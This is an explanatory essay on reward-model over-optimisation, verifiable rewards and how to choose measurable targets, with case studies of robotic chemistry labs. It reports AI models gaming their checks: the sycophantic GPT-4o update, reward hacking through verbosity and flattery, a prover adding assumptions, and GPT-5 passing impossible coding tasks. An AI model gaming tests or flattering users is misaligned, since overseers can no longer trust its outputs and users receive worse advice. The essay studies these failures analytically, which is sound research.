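OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and block releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In this case, the testers' impressions were more informative than the numbers. But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with what happened after.

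Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and has no easy fix. One said that targeted changes might bring small improvements but that a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### How far can developers push a reward model?

A reward model can also fail when too much optimisation against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting the huge number of ratings they needed from people would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It chose between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers, which they treated as the true quality.

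At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell, which is called over-optimisation. One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the drift, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain from selecting better answers, and the second is the loss from selecting answers that the proxy overrates. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β.

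Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when the proxy chooses from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, a third of that gain is lost. With about 24 million, the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random, although the proxy gives it a very high score. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

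They think two kinds of error are involved. If the proxy's score is the true score plus ordinary, well-behaved random noise, optimisation partly selects answers that scored well by chance, so quality still rises, but by less than the proxy predicts. Quality falls when training produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison the proxy learned from, so it keeps rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

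Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Retraining the proxy on new comparisons collected during training should also help, because the proxy then learns from the kinds of answer the model has started to give. The drift penalty kept training from going as far, but the gold score at any given amount of drift was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

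Later research found much the same curve in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a formula from Gao and colleagues also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It can begin before the model has been through its training data once. The survey lists long-windedness, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as ways models raise their scores without improving.

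How much optimisation is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned from people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the drift the developer allows. If the developer allows little drift, extra comparisons are of little use. If there are few comparisons, extra drift risks over-optimisation. The allowed drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

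In the formula, the maximum gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer would have to square that number, for instance from 600 to 360,000, to raise the gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested almost this range, from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The formula explained 99% of the variation for their smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

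True quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A reward model that scores every answer exactly 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour particular kinds of answer. The paper cites an analysis in which, depending on the errors, quality could also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

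Developers therefore can't judge a reward model only by how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their verdicts, notes that earlier research distinguishes this agreement from how good a chatbot becomes after training on the rewards. The fixed set contains few of the strange answers that a chatbot will produce as training pushes it toward higher rewards.

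The experiments with gold models omit a second problem that Gao and colleagues point out, which is that people's ratings can differ from what they want. For example, raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The GPT-4o update looks more like this problem than like a reward model predicting ratings inaccurately, since the users in the A/B test did seem to like the model. Training the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind would have helped it predict their approval without making the advice better.

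### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, as if all raters shared the same tastes and differed only by chance. Random differences do little harm. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy choices, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's real preference, gains in quality still followed much the same pattern.

Lasting differences between raters can produce the same fit as uncertainty within each rater. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. The best fit scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The gap would be the same if every rater were slightly unsure and chose the short answer six times out of ten. A chatbot that always gave short answers would suit everyone fairly well in the second case, but in the first it would disappoint the same 40% of people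 every time.

Training tends to make a model give the answer preferred by a small majority almost every time. A model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would learn to give the short one 60% of the time with a drift penalty of τ = 1, and 98% of the time with a weaker penalty of τ = 0.1.

Comparisons can also hide a good compromise. For example, criticism of a short story could be blunt, gentle, or tactful but clear. If half the raters rank these blunt, tactful, gentle and the other half rank them in reverse, each pair of answers splits the raters 50–50. The reward model then gives all three the same score, although nobody ranks the tactful version last. If raters instead said whether they approved of each answer, Stray's equal-approval standard would identify the tactful version, provided most of both groups approved of it.

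A developer could give different users different answers instead. With 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, OpenAI concluded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and planned to let users choose from several default personalities. Personalization works well for length or formality. It is riskier if the system learns from each user's approval, because users who enjoy flattery would get more of it. Personalization also wouldn't settle disagreements about the same answer, such as whether it has a political slant.

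### Comparing a reward model with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks answers instead of using raters, but developers usually train on different questions with RLVR than with a reward model. If one chatbot trains on mathematics with a verifier and another on conversation with a reward model, a difference between them could come from the questions or from the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the reward separately.

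Each run trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat. For the first two kinds, the reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model without access to it. The chat prompts had no reference answers, so only the reward model could score the responses.

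The table shows two of the tests. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems with known answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply, adjusted for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
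| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

On MATH500, the model trained on chat with a reward model scored 79.2%, and the one trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 79.8%, a difference of three problems. Most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better answer formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's choices. This is good evidence because MATH500 has an answer key.

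In conversation, the chat-trained model scored 61.2% against 29.9%, but the reward accounts for only part of that gap. When Yin and colleagues replaced the verifier with the reward model and kept the mathematics prompts, the score rose by 4.4 points. Switching from mathematics to chat prompts added the other 26.9. On prompts from many subjects, replacing the verifier added more, 12.7 points. Correct answers to a mathematics problem differ little in helpfulness, so a reward model has less effect there.

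The missing combination, chat prompts with a verifier, requires someone to write reference answers. Where experts have written them, checking is possible well beyond mathematics. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, used two language models to compare answers with expert references in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. The two graders agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.88. But a message from someone who wants to talk about a bad day has no reference answer.

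The results for conversation need more caution than those for mathematics. No people rated the replies. The judge was another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which may give high scores to the same qualities as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the scores fell to 21.9% for the chat-trained model and 8.9% for the one trained with a verifier on mathematics. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Their conclusion that the advantage is not an artefact of the judge seems too strong, since both judges may give high scores to the kind of answer that preference training produces, and neither would necessarily penalise sycophancy.

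The models were also small. Even the version with 8 billion parameters, which gave similar results (81.0% on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4% after verifier training), is far smaller than a leading commercial model. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the smaller model's MATH500 score to 76.4%, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. A verifier may matter more when a system has to solve problems that its raters couldn't judge, as in research mathematics.

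The runs used no drift penalty and lasted only 60 rounds of training. AlpacaEval scores were still rising as the researchers added chat prompts, so the experiment doesn't show where over-optimisation would begin.

Developers can use both kinds of reward. The smaller model achieved its highest MATH500 score, 83.2%, when it was trained first with the verifier on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat. With this training it scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval, well above the 29.9% from training with the verifier alone but below the 61.2% from chat training alone.

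### Taste, tone and prose

Preference is the right target when pleasing the user is the whole purpose. If someone asks for two limericks and finds one funnier, no measurement could show that the other amuses them more. The same applies to whether a reply should be formal or casual, or use emoji.

If the person then asks whether the limerick is good enough to publish, they want to know how an editor would react. They may enjoy hearing "yes" even if it's false. A useful test is whether they would still prefer that answer after learning what the editor thought. Many requests combine both kinds of question. A user can reasonably decide how gently a chatbot should criticise their work, but that preference shouldn't determine whether it mentions a serious flaw.

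Prose is harder to measure because it usually has readers besides the person who asked for it, and they may disagree. Expert and lay readers may notice different things. There was a similar split over GPT-4o's tone, when some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about a model that ordinary users seemed to like.

Pooling everyone's choices can hide the experts' view. Suppose 50 editors and 950 other readers compare two openings for a story. If 80% of the editors but only 40% of the other readers prefer the first, it gets 420 votes out of 1,000. A reward model trained on these choices would score the second opening higher, and the score would not show that most editors disagreed. A developer could avoid this by training a separate reward model for each group and choosing between them depending on the text's purpose. The developer might use the editors' model for a submission to a literary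 magazine and the other readers' model for a bedtime story.

A single score also doesn't show why readers liked a piece. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, argue that such scores don't capture the many aspects of quality in creative writing. In their method, one model writes a rubric for each request and another uses it to choose between two answers. Both receive a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference. This improved results on tests of reward models by 4.7% on average. People can read the criteria, as they can with a medical rubric, but if the original raters liked ornate prose, the rubric would probably reward it too.

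## What the cases have in common, tested on laboratory chemistry

The table compares the nine cases. The error figures can't be ranked against each other because each measures something different.

| Case | Target | Is the definition agreed? | Delay and cost of the check | Measured error | Under optimisation | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Machine-checked proof | Yes, for validity | Computing time | 4.3% of Lean statements in one study differed from the paper | A system added assumptions that made a theorem easier | Interest, novelty, clarity |
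| Programs proved correct | Formal specification | Yes for narrow properties, no for harm | Computing time, once someone has written the specification | Nearly a quarter of inspected successes had weak or mistranslated specifications | Some programs passed without following the instructions | Speed, code outside the proof |
| Software judged by tests | Share of tasks that pass | Mostly | Fast and cheap | Stronger tests rejected 19.8% of passing patches | GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks | Code quality |
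| Forecasting | Score against the outcome | Usually | Cheap, but takes weeks to decades | 0.8% of checked cases in one thesis leaked the answer | Leaks can inflate scores on past questions | Questions that never resolve |
| Medical advice | Physicians' rubric | Partly | Fast, once physicians have written the rubric | Physicians agreed on 55.9% of ethics answers | Longer answers can score higher | What happens to patients |
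| Driving | Crash rate | Yes for crashes, no for "safe enough" | Up to hundreds of millions of miles | About 32% of human injury crashes go unreported | Untested for crashes; disengagement rates are easy to lower | Dangerous acts that cause no crash |
| Risk scores and hiring | Error rates or impact ratio | No | Immediate for hiring, two years for reoffending | 28% to 70% of published ratios could be below 0.8, depending on missing data | Random selection would give a good ratio | How well applicants would do the job |
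| Political questions | Equal helpfulness to both sides | No | Fast and cheap | Two model graders had a kappa of 0.55 | Untested | Truth, and which side a model favours |
| Conversation | Learned preference | No written definition | Fast, once people have rated answers | Unknown, as true quality has no agreed measure | Quality rose and then fell in simulations | Long-term interests, minority tastes |

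Most of these errors arise outside the calculation. An auditor can divide two selection rates correctly and still get a misleading ratio because some applicants did not give their sex.

A property can also be quick to check without having an agreed definition. The impact ratio takes a moment to calculate but captures only one disputed idea of fairness. Almost everyone agrees on what a crash is, but counting enough of them can take years.

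The targets with the worst record under optimisation are mostly the ones developers have optimised hardest. Tests and reward models score outputs quickly and cheaply, so developers can use them in training, where a model has many chances to find their flaws. Crash rates may look more robust partly because nobody has trained a system on them at a similar scale.

### Choosing a target for each property

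It makes more sense to choose a target for each property of an output than for a whole domain, because domains contain both properties that can be checked and properties that can't. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is interesting. In road safety, engineers can prove that a following distance prevents collisions in a model and count crashes on real roads, but neither the proof nor the count shows how many deaths a society should accept.

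One objection is that someone has to combine the measurements of separate properties into an overall judgment. Advice that would endanger a patient can get a decent total under a rubric that scores good and bad points separately. METR's maintainers avoided this by judging each patch as a whole, which is slower and less consistent. Dividing a task into properties makes the measurements clearer, but developers still have to decide which failures no strength can offset.

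Forecasting fits the generalisation worst. Accuracy is the same property whether the question is about next month or 2040, but only the forecast about next month can be scored soon. How soon accuracy can be measured depends on the individual question and when it resolves. The generalisation holds if "property" includes the kind of output and the time by which someone needs the score.

### Where human judgement goes

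Formalising a target still requires human judgement. In the Navier–Stokes problem, this included the choice to allow an external force in the official statement. For following distance, it included setting parameters such as how hard the front car might brake. For risk scores, it included choosing a label that used an arrest as evidence of an offence.

Formalising a target is still useful because it leaves people far less to check, as with the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and because they make the remaining judgement once and in public, where others can criticise it. But a mistake in the formal statement affects every output checked against it, while a careless referee's mistake affects only one paper.

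The compression library fits the pattern least well, because everyone who compresses a file wants the same file back, so there was hardly any judgement to move. Someone still had to decide which functions the theorem would cover, and it did not cover the file reader that crashed.

### Using preferences and measurements to check each other

People's ratings tend to go wrong by favouring whatever pleases the rater, and measurements by ignoring whatever the procedure doesn't count. Ratings therefore seem most useful for finding what a metric leaves out, and measurements for finding where raters are mistaken. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, often for poor code quality. Testing on mathematics problems with known answers showed that a small model trained only on preferences had also become better at reasoning.

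A second measure can check the training target only if the two are independent. OpenAI's A/B test did not detect the flattery in a GPT-4o update because the test measured users' approval, which the company had also used in training. A language model that grades answers may have been trained on the same kind of ratings as the model it grades.

A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong, and both may be right if they measure different things, as with Grok's conflicting results on political bias.

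Driving is the hardest case for this generalisation, because passengers see too few crashes for their ratings to expose a mistake in the crash statistics.

### A robotic laboratory and its 41 new compounds

Laboratory chemistry is a useful test because it wasn't one of the nine cases and because instruments produce the score. The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

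*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab worked. The researchers chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots then mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up half or less of the product, another algorithm suggested a new recipe. The lab tested 353 recipes in all.

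X-ray diffraction works because atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern. X-rays scattered by the crystal reinforce each other at certain angles, which produces a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend partly on which elements sit where. A powder of several substances produces all their peaks at once, so someone has to work out which combination explains them.

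The A-Lab automated this in two steps. First, a neural network proposed which substances were present. The researchers had trained it on 200 simulated patterns for each candidate, varied to reflect impurities and other imperfections. They gave the lab no measured patterns for the targets, so they simulated the targets' patterns from calculated structures. To estimate confidence, they ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of certain connections switched off at random, and counted how many gave the same answer.

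The other step was Rietveld refinement, in which a program calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should produce. It then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms, the size of the grains and the share of each substance until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A second AI agent chose which values to adjust, aiming to minimize the difference between the two patterns. The lab read the target's share of the product from the best match.

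### What other chemists saw in the data

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 products that the lab had classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

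- The calculated pattern matched the measured one very badly (18 products).
- The researchers had used a different structure in the analysis from the one they had predicted (8 products).
- The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing showed that the atoms were in order (24 products).
- The compound was already in a standard database (3 products).

The error about order is the most revealing. In an ordered compound, each element has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. The researchers took their targets from a database that contains only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered substance can look like a new material.

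One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The predicted structure would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Leeman and colleagues think the product was a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for many years.

The ordered and disordered versions of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen have almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so diffraction alone could hardly distinguish them. The disordered version is related to Naples Yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

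Leeman and colleagues object to looking only for evidence that the target is present. Before claiming a new material, a chemist should check whether known substances could explain the pattern equally well. Their own analysis is weaker because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their alternative explanations are definitive.

The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, they say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and analysed the remaining 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, so the lab's record is now 36 out of 57. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

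The two sides still disagree about how well the lab identified its products, but part of the dispute arises because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the lab can succeed by making a substance that chemists already know. By that definition, four of the lab's 40 reported successes are in doubt. If success means discovering a new material, Leeman and colleagues would reject all 40.

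### GPT-5 and the cost of a glowing protein

A newer laboratory used a much more clearly defined target. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments to reduce the cost of making a protein (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, February 2026).

Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture that includes the contents of broken bacteria, DNA and a range of chemicals, instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, chose a protein that glows, so an instrument could estimate the amount from the light. The target was

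cost per gram = cost of the ingredients per litre / grams of protein per litre.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, and software rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed and incubated the reactions in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, measured the glow and returned the results to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds and six months, the lab tested 29,527 different mixtures. (The figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008.)

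The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. The ingredients for a litre cost about 23% less by the formula, and each litre produced 27% more protein. Smith and colleagues used the same prices as the earlier researchers wherever they could, so the improvement doesn't come from a cheaper supplier.

They also measured the error in their check. Each plate had four copies of each mixture and a purified sample of the protein for calibration. At first, the standard deviation among copies was often more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff changed some of the chemical stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical figure then fell to 17%.

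Even that much noise matters when a lab picks the best of many mixtures. Suppose 1,000 mixtures were equally good and the lab averaged the results from four copies of each. With 17% variation between copies, the top-scoring mixture would seem about 28% better than average by chance alone. The $422 figure avoids most of this problem because it comes from fresh tests in small tubes. But the next two mixtures cost $425 and $430, and the tests were too noisy to determine which of the three was best.

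The container also affected the result. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because it received less oxygen there. Another mixture cost $430 in tubes and produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, although the copies varied widely. The low cost measured in tubes, for one glowing protein, may therefore not hold in an industrial tank or for a drug.

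### How the five questions would have done

Asking whether informed people agree on the definition would have identified the main problem with the A-Lab's announcement before the experiments began. Chemists don't always agree on what makes a material new. They may differ, for example, over whether silicon with a small added impurity is a different material from pure silicon. Cost per gram is much less open to dispute once everyone uses the same prices.

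Both laboratories would have done well on speed and cost. An X-ray scan took eight minutes, and the protein reactions usually ran for about 20 hours. But a fast check is less useful if it is unreliable. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that people still have to verify and interpret its results.

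Asking how often the check is wrong would also have helped. The A-Lab's developers could have given the system known disordered compounds and counted how often it reported an ordered one. A newer system, described in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), uses a well-understood battery material as its test case, so researchers can compare what the AI learns with what chemists already know. Even if the A-Lab's developers had asked about the error rate, they would have needed knowledge of chemistry to decide to test disorder in particular.

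The question about optimisation would have been less helpful in predicting the A-Lab's errors. Of the 36 confirmed compounds, 30 came from the recipes suggested at the start, before the lab began learning from its failures. The lab therefore had little chance to learn how to pass the check without making the right compound. The optimisation pressure was in the analysis, where the program searched for the structure that best matched the measured pattern. With enough adjustable values, the program can closely match the wrong structure to the pattern.

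One protection is to hide part of the evidence from the system being optimised. *OPERA* (2026) describes a language-model system for optics experiments whose success is judged against a reference it can't see while making decisions. The system also receives separate reports on several physical conditions, since a single score can omit some of them.

Asking what each target leaves out would have raised the right doubts about both laboratories. Many chemical societies require researchers to report how much of each element a new material contains, but X-ray diffraction doesn't measure this directly. The cost per gram includes the ingredients but not the robots or the staff.

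The five questions don't cover who or what deserves credit for a good score. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial contents. They then gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the best published recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but we can't tell from the cost per gram how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that much of an automated laboratory's autonomy comes from calibrated instruments, scheduling software and error handling.

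A developer could measure GPT-5's contribution by comparing it with a standard optimisation program given the same ingredients, equipment and number of attempts. Another laboratory would have to repeat the cheaper recipe to find out whether it works elsewhere. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends independent replication and the reporting of failed experiments.
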